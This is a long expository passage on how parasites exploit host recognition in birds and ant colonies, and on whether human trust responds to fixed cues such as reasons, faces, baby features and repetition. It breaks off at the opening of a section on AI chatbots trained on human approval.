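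Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) argue in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* that Hauber left out an essential part of the retaliation strategy. His retaliators are no more likely than other parasites to lay in the replacement nest, whereas theirs return to the same host and destroy its later clutches until it accepts the parasite's egg. They also find that farming alone does not make hosts accept, because the farmers in their model destroy a nest before laying in it, whatever the host would have done. But if cowbirds destroy only nests without a cowbird egg, as they seemed to in Illinois, keeping the egg protects the host from farming too.

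### Coerced and deceived hosts

A host that mistakes a cuckoo's egg for its own would benefit from telling the two apart more accurately. A coerced host may already recognise the parasite's egg but keep it because rejecting it would be worse. Better recognition would not help that host, but hiding the nest or driving the parasite away might. The phoebe may accept the egg without being deceived or coerced, because a bird with no rule for recognising foreign eggs would keep it anyway.

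Prothonotary warblers already accept cowbird eggs, and researchers removed the eggs in the experiment, so it does not show that the host recognises them. Retaliation could stop rejection from spreading in such a species even if no warbler ever noticed a foreign egg, because any bird born with a tendency to eject foreign eggs would raise fewer young.

Magpies provide better evidence that a host can recognise an egg and still accept it. Some reject cuckoo eggs, but Juan José Soler and colleagues reported in 1999 that magpies could switch to accepting them after losing a nest, as Abou Chakra and colleagues' model requires. The birds may have switched because they had less time left to start a third clutch, rather than because they connected the loss with their earlier rejection.

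## Parasites inside ant colonies: copied scents and sounds

A parasite that gets into an ant colony can gain far more than a cuckoo gets from a pair of warblers, because hundreds of workers may guard and feed it, in some cases for almost two years. About 10,000 species of insects and other arthropods live as parasites in ant nests, even though ants attack most intruders.

### How ants recognise nestmates

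A thin layer of waxy hydrocarbons covers an ant's body, keeps it from drying out and carries the colony's odour. According to *Friends and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View*, colonies of the same species have the same hydrocarbons but in different proportions. An ant detects another ant's blend when its antennae touch or nearly touch the other ant.

*Wax On, Wax Off* describes recognition as comparing a label with a template. The label is the blend on the other ant's body, and the template is the range of blends that the receiver's nervous system treats as acceptable. If the label falls too far outside that range, the receiver rejects the other ant.

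Ants seem to learn the template soon after they emerge as adults. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* reports that newly emerged workers carry no recognition cues, and that other colonies readily accept them if researchers move them. Within a few days they take on the nest's odour, and other colonies no longer accept them. Researchers can even raise young workers of two species together, and the ants end up with a mixture of both species' hydrocarbons.

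The template keeps changing after this early period, because the colony's odour changes too. Nestmates also differ from one another. Suppose a colony's average blend has three compounds in the proportions 50:30:20, and one healthy worker carries them at 56:26:18, a total difference of 12 percentage points. Workers that attacked at any difference above 10 would attack her, so they have to tolerate at least 12. An ant from another colony, at 35:30:35, differs by 30 points and is easy to reject. But a parasite at 45:30:25 differs by only 10, so it gets in without matching the colony exactly. Real blends contain many more compounds, but workers still have to tolerate some difference, as cuckoo hosts do with their acceptance thresholds.

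Some tolerance may come from workers learning several odours separately. Neupert, Hornung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants*, added one or two new hydrocarbons to parts of a carpenter ant colony. Workers learned the new blend but still accepted ants carrying the old one.

Ants also seem to react more to unfamiliar compounds than to missing ones. Fernando Guerrieri and colleagues reported in 2009 that carpenter ants attacked ants carrying compounds their own colony lacked, but tolerated ants that lacked some of the colony's compounds. If other species follow the same rule, a parasite can enter a colony either by matching its scent or by having almost no scent.

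### Making, borrowing or doing without

Some parasites make the host's compounds themselves. The best-studied are caterpillars of the large blue butterflies, which chemically resemble ants before they have touched one. In 1999 Toshiharu Akino and colleagues identified the hydrocarbons that one species, *Phengaris rebeli*, shares with its host. They also showed that host workers respond to dummies treated with the caterpillar's chemicals, so the scent works without the caterpillar's shape or movements.

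Other parasites pick up the odour by contact. *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues, 2011) describes a Malaysian silverfish, *Malayatelura ponerophila*, that steals food from its host ants. The researchers put a chemical tracer on worker ants and later found it on the silverfish. When they kept silverfish away from the ants for several days, the silverfish's scent matched the ants' less closely and the ants attacked them more. This is good evidence that the acquired scent protects the silverfish, although isolation could also have changed their behaviour.

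Before entering a host colony, a queen of the parasitic ant *Polyrhachis lamellidens* acquires host odour by climbing onto a host worker and rubbing its whole body. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* reports that a host-like body surface is enough to trigger this behaviour in the laboratory, so the parasite itself seems to rely on a simple response rule.

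A parasite can also carry so few hydrocarbons that ants have little to recognise, which biologists call chemical insignificance. *Double Deception* describes a jumping spider, *Peckhamia*, that looks like a carpenter ant but does not match its scent. The spider carries about a fifth as much hydrocarbon as the ants and a sixth as much as spiders that do not mimic ants. The ants bite it less than they bite other spiders, but nobody has shown that the low quantity protects it. *Peckhamia* is not a nest parasite, but parasites of ants and social wasps often have similarly low levels when they enter a nest.

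Each method has a drawback. Hydrocarbons hold in water, and *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts* found that parasites with few of them do more to avoid drying out. A scent picked up from the host fades without contact. A close match to one host's scent can reveal the parasite to another host. *Cuticular Lipids as a Cross-Talk among Ants, Plants and Butterflies* reports that ants on the usual food plant of caterpillars of the butterfly *Arhopala dajagaka* treat them as nestmates, while ants on other plants treat them as intruders.

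Researchers often can't easily tell whether a parasite makes its hosts' scent itself or picks it up from them, as *Hydrocarbon Signatures of the Ectoparasitoid Sphecophaga vesparum Shows Wasp Host Dependency* notes. A parasite that lives in a nest would smell like its hosts either way. To find out where the scent comes from, researchers have to test the parasite before it meets any ants, or follow a tracer, as von Beeren and colleagues did.

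### How a large blue gets into the nest

Biologists used to put the European large blues in their own genus, *Maculinea*. Als and colleagues (2004) placed them within the Asian genus *Phengaris* in a family tree, and many researchers now use that name.

The female butterfly lays her eggs on a particular plant, which for *P. rebeli* is a gentian. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants* reports that *P. rebeli* eggs hatch after about four days and that the caterpillars feed on the plant for 10 to 14 days. After their third moult they drop to the ground, at less than 2% of their final weight. A foraging *Myrmica* worker finds the caterpillar, treats it like an ant larva and carries it into the nest.

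Inside the nest, caterpillars of *P. arion* and *P. teleius* are predators that spend most of their time in outlying chambers and come out to eat ant larvae. Caterpillars of *P. alcon* and *P. rebeli* stay among the ant brood, where workers feed them mouth to mouth. Biologists call these last two the cuckoo species, and Als's evolutionary tree suggests that they evolved from predatory ancestors.

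When a *P. rebeli* caterpillar first enters a nest, its scent only roughly matches that of the ants. Within days it carries additional hydrocarbons that bring its scent closer to that of its main host, *Myrmica schencki*. These make *M. schencki* more likely to accept it, but they make it a poor match for other ants. The caterpillars die more than 30 times as often in nests of *M. sabuleti* as in nests of *M. schencki*.

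When food is short, workers feed these caterpillars in preference to the colony's own larvae, and in a starving colony they may even kill ant brood to feed them. When something disturbs the nest, workers rescue the caterpillars before the larvae. The caterpillars' resemblance to ant larvae explains why workers accept them, but not why workers favour them over real ant larvae.

### Sounds like a queen's

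*Myrmica* adults make faint chirps by scraping a spike on one part of the body against a ridged surface on the next. In *Queen ants make distinctive sounds that are mimicked by a butterfly social parasite*, Barbero, Thomas and colleagues (2009) recorded *M. schencki* queens and workers and found that they sounded different. NASW's *A Parasite that Uses Acoustical Mimicry to Fool Ants* (2009) reports that the queen's sound organ was 44% longer than a worker's and its ridges 33% further apart.

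The researchers then played the recordings to workers through small speakers. Workers stood motionless on the speaker, in the posture they use when guarding a queen, more often when it played queen sounds than when it played worker sounds. *P. rebeli* caterpillars and pupae also make sounds, though with different organs. These sounds were roughly a quarter closer to the queens' than to the workers' on a measure that combined pitch, pulse length and pulse rate. Workers guarded a speaker playing pupal sounds as often as one playing queen sounds. Caterpillar sounds had a slightly weaker effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

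The parasitic caterpillars smell like *Myrmica* larvae, but those larvae are silent, so the caterpillars cannot be copying them when they chirp. Workers tend the caterpillars while ant queens treat them as rivals, which fits the idea that the caterpillars sound like queens.

Queens of the three *Myrmica* species that researchers have compared sound almost the same but smell different. A caterpillar's sound should therefore work in the nests of several host species, while its scent limits it to one or a few. This fits the survival figures, since a *P. rebeli* caterpillar in the nest of the wrong species usually dies, however well it imitates a queen's sound.

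Other nest parasites also use sound. *Myrmica karavajevi*, an ant with no workers of its own, lives in the colonies of other *Myrmica* species. Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021) found that host workers rescue its pupae before their own brood (*The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*). *The Pied Piper* describes a beetle, *Paussus favieri*, whose sounds affect ants' behaviour in more varied ways than a caterpillar's do, perhaps because the adult beetle moves around the nest and interacts with the ants in more situations.

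### Mimicry or a supernormal stimulus?

If the caterpillar's sound drew more attention than a real queen's, it would be a supernormal stimulus, as the oversized egg is for a gull. The best evidence on this comes from *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics as a Strategy to Infiltrate and Exploit* (Sala, Casacci and colleagues, 2014). The researchers put ten *Myrmica scabrinodis* workers at a time in a small box with two speakers under the soil. One speaker played white noise and the other played a recording of a queen, a worker or a caterpillar. They counted how often workers walked onto a speaker, touched it with their antennae, guarded it, dug above it or turned abruptly towards it.

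Workers responded most strongly to the sounds of queens and of *P. alcon* caterpillars from inside the nest, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The caterpillars were about 4 decibels louder than the queens, or roughly two and a half times the sound power. The speakers reproduced these natural volumes, so the caterpillar sounds exaggerated the queens' in at least one respect, loudness, but the workers did not respond measurably more to them.

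The result supports mimicry, but it does not prove that queen and caterpillar sounds are equally effective. The team compared each sound with white noise, and queen sounds with worker sounds, but did not compare queen sounds with caterpillar sounds. Ants given a direct choice between those two might show a small preference.

The comparison with ant brood gives a different answer, because workers feed cuckoo caterpillars before their own larvae. But the caterpillar smells like a larva and sounds like a queen, and its sound gets about as much attention as a queen's. Mimicry of two different members of the colony can explain the better treatment without any exaggerated cue. Workers may also rescue the caterpillar because they favour any brood that makes a sound, rather than because it sounds like a queen. Older *Myrmica* pupae make sounds too, and workers rescue them before larvae and eggs.

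Nobody has shown that sound causes the extra feeding. In the playback tests, the ants responded to a speaker, which they could guard but not feed. To test the link, researchers could silence some caterpillars, or play queen sounds beside ordinary ant larvae, and measure how much food the workers bring.

The predatory *P. teleius* uses sound differently. Before adoption its call is about as loud as a queen's, but inside the nest it is about 8 decibels quieter. Sala and colleagues suggest that the louder call helps hold a worker's attention during adoption, which can take hours in this species. In the nest, a caterpillar that eats ant larvae has little reason to attract workers. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings came from only five caterpillars at each stage.

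### Why some hosts cannot escape

Ants could escape these butterflies by evolving a different scent. Nash, Als and colleagues (2008), in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly*, compared the Alcon blue with two of its hosts, *Myrmica rubra* and *M. ruginodis*. The more closely the caterpillars' chemistry matched a host's, the more easily they exploited its colonies. The geographic pattern suggested that the butterfly is in a continuing arms race with *M. rubra*, whose populations differ genetically from place to place, but not with *M. ruginodis*.

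National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* attributes the difference to how the ants mate. *M. ruginodis* queens travel further and often mate with males from places without the butterfly. Genes from these males dilute any local resistance.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that in a parasitised area, ants with a gene for an unusual scent leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as ants without it. Each generation, a share *m* of the local genes comes from unparasitised areas where the gene is absent. A rare resistance gene spreads only if

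(1 − *m*) × (1 + *s*) > 1.

If it does spread, its share of the population settles at

[(1 − *m*) × (1 + *s*) − 1] / *s*.

With a 10% advantage (*s* = 0.1), the results are as follows.

| Genes arriving from outside each generation | Final share of the resistance gene |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 0% |

Resistance can therefore disappear even where it is useful. But populations can adapt locally without complete isolation if selection is strong enough. *Strong Gene Flow Undermines Local Adaptations in a Host Parasite System* reports that an Alpine paper wasp's genes move freely between nearby populations that face different levels of parasitism by another wasp, which challenges the view that adaptation needs restricted gene flow.

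David Nash suspects that *M. ruginodis* serves the Alcon blue butterfly as a back-up host when *M. rubra* becomes too resistant. He also found at least one place where *M. rubra* smelled very different and had no contact with the butterfly. These ants may have won their arms race, after which the butterfly abandoned them, or they may have evolved a different scent for an unrelated reason. Nash (2008) warns in a separate review that processes other than coevolution can produce the geographic patterns that biologists take as evidence for it.

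### Slave-making ants

A parasite that can control what its hosts learn does not need to disguise itself. Amazon ants (*Polyergus*), a type of slave-making ant, raid the nests of related ants and carry pupae home. The workers emerge there without a colony odour. They take on the odour of the raiders' nest, learn it as their own, and then gather food and care for the raiders' brood.

This is close to the misimprinting that could lead a cuckoo's host to reject its own chicks. Learning the surrounding odour is normally safe for an ant, because it nearly always emerges in its mother's nest. A worker captured in a raid emerges in the raiders' nest and learns their odour instead, with no earlier experience that could correct the mistake.

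A young Amazon ant queen also has to take over a colony of the host species before she can produce raiders. Christine Johnson and colleagues reported in 2001 that after a *Polyergus breviceps* queen kills the host queen, the invader's hydrocarbons come to resemble those of the dead queen. The workers attack the invader at first but begin grooming her after the killing, probably because she has picked up their queen's scent.

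In 2009 Alexandra Achenbach and Susanne Foitzik reported that enslaved *Temnothorax* workers killed many of their captors' pupae instead of raising them. These workers no longer live with their own queen, so it is not obvious how natural selection could favour this behaviour. One possibility is that killing the pupae weakens the slave-making colony, which then carries out fewer raids on the captives' relatives nearby.

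### Turning workers against their own queen

Many parasitic queens kill the host queen themselves. *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies* lists stinging, throttling and cutting off the antennae or head among their methods. In a 2025 report in *Current Biology*, Keizo Takasuka and colleagues described two parasitic species whose queens make the host workers kill their own queen.

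Taku Shimada, an ant enthusiast in Japan, made the first observation. *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother* (Tomma, 2025) describes how he left a *Lasius orientalis* queen overnight with a few *L. flavus* workers so that she took on their odour. The next day she entered their colony almost unchallenged, and some workers fed her. When the invader reached the resident queen, she sprayed her with fluid from her abdomen. The workers became agitated and attacked the resident queen, their mother.

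The invader sprayed the host queen 16 times in 20 hours, according to Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*. The queen died after four days. The invader began laying eggs about ten days later, and within about a year all of the roughly 3,000 workers were her offspring. In the other case, an *L. umbratus* queen rubbed a captured *L. japonicus* worker over her body before entering its colony. She sprayed the host queen only twice, and the workers killed their queen within half a day.

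The invader fakes membership for herself, but the spray makes a genuine member seem foreign. Takasuka and colleagues think it changes the queen's odour so much that the workers no longer recognise her. This would fit a rule of attacking anything that carries the wrong compounds, since she presumably still has her own hydrocarbons underneath.

The fluid is probably formic acid, but the researchers have not confirmed this. Formic acid alarms many ants related to *Lasius*, so the workers may attack because the spray provokes them, whether or not they still recognise their queen. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting synthetic formic acid on a queen, an ordinary nestmate and a nearby object. If the acid works by alarm alone, the workers should attack anything near the smell. The published accounts describe only one takeover by each species, both in artificial nests, so it is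 unclear how often the method succeeds in the wild.

Workers sometimes kill their queen even when no parasite is involved. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, observed *Temnothorax* workers driving out or killing queens soon after winter. The colonies shrank, but the workers produced their own sons for several years afterward. The *Lasius* workers get no such benefit from raising the invader's young.

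Stricter scent recognition would protect a colony against a caterpillar or silverfish with an imperfect scent, but it could make this attack easier, because an invader would need less spray to make the workers' queen smell like a stranger. A better defence would be for workers to stop the invader before she reaches the queen, or to ignore a sudden change in the odour of an ant they have been tending.

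## Does human trust respond to fixed triggers?

The American psychologist Robert Cialdini argues that people sometimes respond to a single cue much as a nesting bird does. In *Influence, New and Expanded*, he describes an experiment in which a turkey hen attacks a stuffed polecat, a natural enemy, when someone pulls it towards her on a string. If the polecat contains a recorder playing the cheeping of turkey chicks, she gathers it underneath her. When the recorder stops, she attacks again.

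Cialdini compares the turkey hen with people who agree to a request without thinking about it. In *Scientific American* (2001), he listed six tendencies behind such agreement: reciprocation, consistency, social validation (doing what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. In a note to an earlier edition of *Influence*, he accepts that automatic behaviour in people is usually learned, is more flexible than fixed action patterns and has more triggers.

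Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, argues more broadly in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) that human instincts for food, sex and company evolved on the savannah and now respond to exaggerated versions of what they evolved for, such as sweets, pornography and television. The evidence is probably best for food. In a 2019 study, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital and eat as much as they liked, spending two weeks each on ultra-processed and unprocessed meals. The participants ate about 500 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet, although the meals served contained similar amounts of sugar, fat and fibre.

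However, a person can want another biscuit while knowing exactly what is in it, so overeating is weak evidence about whether people can be made to trust somebody.

### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for checking claims and the people who make them. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, but if listeners usually lost by listening, they would do better to ignore speakers. People communicate a great deal, which suggests that they calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit.

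Daniel Gilbert's experiments in the early 1990s seemed to show that people believe a statement first and check it afterwards. His participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true.

Sperber and his colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care whether a monishna is a star. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found that people did not automatically accept them. Sperber and his colleagues compare vigilance to the attention people pay on a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without worrying because they are always half watching where others are going, and they watch more closely when somebody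 behaves oddly.

Some of this ability appears early. At 16 months, children notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and by age three they prefer informants who have been accurate and who mean well. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that sensitivity to hesitation may be innate, whereas people learn from their culture to distrust salespeople and advertisements. The learned part can therefore change within a lifetime, but only if people can find out which cues mislead them.

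Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extended the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He reviewed propaganda, advertising and religious missions, and concluded that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail, especially when they conflict with what people already believe. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments supports this for American elections. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign advertising and canvassing on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. But campaigns sometimes changed votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. Vigilance seems to protect people best when they already have an opinion or some knowledge to check a claim against.

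Vigilance can also fail in groups. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses communities that do not welcome dissent, whose members seem to drop their usual caution about a shared belief. This is hard to explain if vigilance is always active, unless members care more about loyalty to the group than about whether the belief is true.

### When it pays to believe by default

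Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) is closer to Gilbert's view. Levine holds that people normally assume others are honest without considering the alternative, and suspect deception only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction. Sperber and colleagues object that people could not notice such prompts unless they were already paying some attention. The disagreement is partly about what to call this background monitoring, since both sides accept that people believe most of what they hear and become more critical when they have a reason.

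Levine argues for the default on the grounds that most people seldom lie and that lies are hard to spot. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that he published with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster in 2010, about 60% reported telling no lies the previous day, and about 5% told half of the lies. In a large set of lie-detection experiments that Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined in 2006, participants correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, an average of 54%, which is barely better than chance.

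Let *q* be the share of statements that are lies. Someone who believes everything is right 1 − *q* of the time. Someone who judges each speaker with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found is right

0.61 × (1 − *q*) + 0.47 × *q*

of the time. If 5% of statements are lies, the believer is right 95% of the time and the judge about 60%. Judging becomes more accurate only when more than about 45% of statements are lies.

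Accuracy is not all that matters, because believing a lie can do more harm than doubting the truth. Let *c* be the harm from believing a lie and *b* the harm from rejecting a true statement. Judging then pays if

0.47 × *q* × *c* > 0.39 × (1 − *q*) × *b*.

With 5% lies, *c* has to be about 16 times *b*. The ratio might be that high when a stranger asks for someone's savings, but not when a stranger gives directions. A reed warbler faces the same problem with a suspect egg, and believing people by default is sensible for much the same reason that accepting eggs by default is sensible for the warbler.

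These figures are for people who watch a stranger and have nothing to check the statement against. Checking the facts works much better. The default also depends on some people checking, because if nobody did, liars would gain more and *q* would probably rise.

### Four tests

If a human response worked like the simplest sign stimulus, it should pass four tests:

1. One cue is enough by itself.
2. The response grows when the cue is exaggerated beyond its natural range.
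3. Knowing better does not stop it.
4. Experience does not change it.

Many animals would fail this demanding standard. Gull chicks change what they peck at as they grow, and reed warblers reject fewer eggs when cuckoos become rare. The third test has no good equivalent in animals, since a gull can't be told that an egg is made of wood. A response that fails one or two of the tests can still be exploited, but the tests it fails show what would protect people.

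### An empty reason at the photocopier

Cialdini's best-known human example comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier in New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

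| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, roughly "favour plus reason means agree", without considering the reason itself. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference, so even on their own account the word "because" is not enough by itself to make people agree.

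The groups are also very small. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point effect of the empty reason on small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 60 points. The evidence that the empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is weaker still, because the estimated difference is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19. Another problem with the design is that the size of the favour depended partly on how much copying each person had brought. People with a long job may be more relaxed about waiting for someone with five pages, whatever they hear.

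Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Valerie Folkes reported four studies, three of them at photocopiers. According to Gelman, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when they claimed to feel really sick. Both requests contain "because", so people must have been listening to the reason. Langer's team replied that they had never claimed people are always mindless. *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) summarises a study of 129 students in which Scott Key and colleagues replicated the original effect. Students who enjoy thinking hard were as likely to give way as those who do not.

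Even if the effect is real, people may be behaving sensibly. Letting someone copy five pages takes only a minute or so, so weighing up the reason may not be worth the effort. People do seem to have thought about the reason when the favour was large enough to justify it.

### Trustworthy faces

First impressions of faces are much faster and better documented. In 2006 Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov had people rate the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs, shown either for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. Sperber and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73, so a longer look changed them relatively little. *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* describes a later experiment in which 33 milliseconds was enough for judgements above chance.

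People also tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy, but this does not make them right. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, paid participants according to how well they did. In one study, 131 students decided whether to trust strangers with money, and in another, 266 predicted how strangers had behaved. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how trustworthy the strangers actually were. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the results of many studies and found modest accuracy, so faces may carry a little information in some situations, but they are still a poor basis for trust.

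The features that drive these impressions help explain why people form them anyway. *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* reports that a neutral face looks trustworthy if the mouth turns up, and untrustworthy if the eyebrows are set as in anger. A real smile or scowl is evidence of how a person is likely to act in the next few minutes. The shape of a resting mouth sets off the same judgement without providing that evidence. This resembles a sensory trap, except that the person with the upturned mouth need not be exploiting anybody.

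In 2008, Nikolaas Oosterhof and Todorov exaggerated the features that make computer-generated faces look trustworthy or untrustworthy. When they went beyond the range of ordinary faces, the trustworthy faces began to look openly happy and the untrustworthy ones angry. Exaggeration therefore strengthens the impression, but at the extremes people are recognizing an emotion. This differs from an oystercatcher's preference for a giant egg, because a broad smile is well within the range of normal human faces.

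The third test was a mock-trial experiment with 979 participants, which Jaeger and other colleagues published in 2020. Explaining to participants that faces are misleading weakened their belief that character shows in the face, but did not reduce the effect of a defendant's face on their verdicts.

Experience changes what looks trustworthy, and even very fast judgements can be newly learned. In *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, researchers taught 40 people to associate some "Greebles" (unfamiliar computer-generated objects) with trustworthiness and others with untrustworthiness. The participants then rated Greebles that they saw for a tenth of a second. Their ratings followed the training just as clearly for Greebles they had never seen before.

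Researchers disagree about whether people learn their ordinary impressions of faces in this way. Some accounts hold that some links between faces and traits are innate, while Over and Cook think people learn them. *Preferential looking studies of trustworthiness detection confound structural and expressive cues* reports that reliable judgements of trustworthiness appear at about 3 to 5 years of age and become adult-like at 10 to 13. This timing fits the learning account. But in one study, seven-month-old babies looked longer at trustworthy-looking faces, and a second study found this only for faces that also looked dominant. As the paper's title suggests, the babies may have been responding to something like a smile.

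### Baby faces

Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a baby's large head, round cheeks and big eyes trigger care in adults, and he thought they worked like the sign stimuli he had studied in birds. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by altering photographs of real babies. They gave some babies rounder faces and higher foreheads and gave others narrower faces, but kept the proportions within the normal range. The 122 students who rated the photographs found the rounder-faced babies cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after them.

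In 1965 Beatrice Gardner and Lise Wallach showed people outlines of heads in profile. Some outlines that exaggerated the proportions of a baby's head looked more babyish to them than an accurate outline did. Of the four cases, this is the closest to Tinbergen's dummies, because head shape had an effect without colour, movement or sound, and an unrealistic shape had the strongest effect.

Knowing that something is not a baby does not seem to stop the response either, since people still find puppies, dolls and cartoon animals cute. It is less clear how much experience changes the response. Reiner Sprengelmeyer and colleagues found in 2009 that young women noticed small differences in cuteness better than men or postmenopausal women did. This suggests that hormones matter, but it is not much evidence about learning.

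Finding a baby cute is very different from raising it. Judith Langlois and colleagues observed mothers with their newborns and reported in 1995 that the mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful, but all the mothers were looking after their babies. People also have reasons such as kinship, promises and law to care for a child, whereas a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo has no comparable set of reasons to keep feeding a chick with the wrong features.

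The Society for Personality and Social Psychology lists baby-like features, a narrow face and a hint of a smile among the things that make an adult look trustworthy. But the effect of a baby face depends on what is being judged. Leslie Zebrowitz and Susan McDonald examined 506 small-claims cases in 1991 and found that baby-faced defendants did better when they were accused of causing harm on purpose, but worse when they were accused of carelessness. Judges apparently took a baby face as a sign of both innocence and incompetence, so it did not simply make them trust the defendant.

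### Repeated statements

People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat this ease, called fluency, as a sign that the statement is true. In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies and estimated a moderate effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

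In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowledge protects people against repeated falsehoods. Students first rated how interesting a series of statements were. They then rated the truth of a longer list, which repeated some of those statements. Some of the statements were false, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. A quiz at the end showed which facts each student knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who knew the right answer.

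The researchers compared two explanations. People might search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. Or fluency might sometimes settle the matter before they search. Suppose a student retrieves the right answer 80% of the time when she looks for it, and otherwise guesses. She will accept a new false statement 10% of the time. Suppose also that repetition gives fluency a 10% chance of deciding the answer. If she searches her memory first, she accepts the repeated statement

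0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 11%

of the time. If fluency comes first, she accepts it

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 19%

of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why the order matters. Knowledge almost removes the effect in the first case and does little against it in the second, and the students' answers fitted the second better.

Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but the effect of each repetition quickly shrinks. In a study published in 2021, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure increased their perceived truth the most. This pattern resembles the frog's response to chucks, where a sixth makes hardly any difference, rather than an open-ended preference.

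Experience can reverse the tendency to believe statements that are easy to process. Christian Unkelbach reported in 2007 that people trained on statements in which the easy ones were mostly false began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In ordinary life, ease is usually a sign of truth. If most speakers are honest, the statements a person hears repeatedly, and so processes easily, are more likely to be true than a statement chosen at random. Relying on ease is therefore reasonable for the same reason as believing by default. Maynard points out that fluent speech on a difficult subject also normally shows that a human speaker has organised knowledge, but this need not be true of AI systems.

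### From an impression to a decision

The table summarises how the four responses do. None of them clearly passes every test.

| Response | One cue is enough | Grows with exaggeration | Survives knowing better | Unchanged by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing after an empty reason | Perhaps, for small favours | Not tested | Unclear | Unclear |
| Judging a face trustworthy | Yes | Yes, until it looks like an emotion | Largely | No |
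| Finding a baby face cute | Yes | Yes, in simple drawings | Yes | Unclear |
| Believing a repeated statement | It shifts the judgement | Yes, but less each time | Partly | No |

The responses that best fit the idea of a fixed trigger are ratings and feelings, which involve no risk to the person who has them. But people deciding whether to rely on somebody usually have other information and something to lose. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) measured trust with and without such information, using the same kind of faces. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to give a partner, the money grows, and the partner decides how much to return. When players saw only a face, they invested 42% more in partners who looked trustworthy. When they also knew the partner's past behavior, the difference fell to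 6%.

So better information removed about six-sevenths of the effect, as one would expect if people use the face mainly as a substitute for evidence they don't have. This is also good evidence against a fixed trigger, because a turkey hen that relied only on cheeping would ignore what the polecat had done before.

The remaining 6% also matters, because the players had no good reason to consider the face. Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Can I Trust This Person?*, note that judgements based on faces tend to guide decisions even when people have more informative cues. Over and Cook cite research linking first impressions to hiring, criminal sentences and election results, where a small bias can affect many people.

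Feelings about a person may also adjust less than decisions do. In *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, participants played a game with partners who cooperated or cheated, and later rated how likeable each one was. They liked cooperators more than cheats, but a partner's face affected the ratings much more than the partner's behaviour did. The participants had met many partners and may have forgotten who had cheated them, but they saw each partner's face again when giving the rating. More generally, people have to remember or look up someone's record, while a misleading cue is present at every meeting.

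## AI systems trained on human approval and the cues people trust

The faces in the trust game looked trustworthy or untrustworthy by chance, whereas developers shape an AI chatbot's answers partly according to which answers people like.

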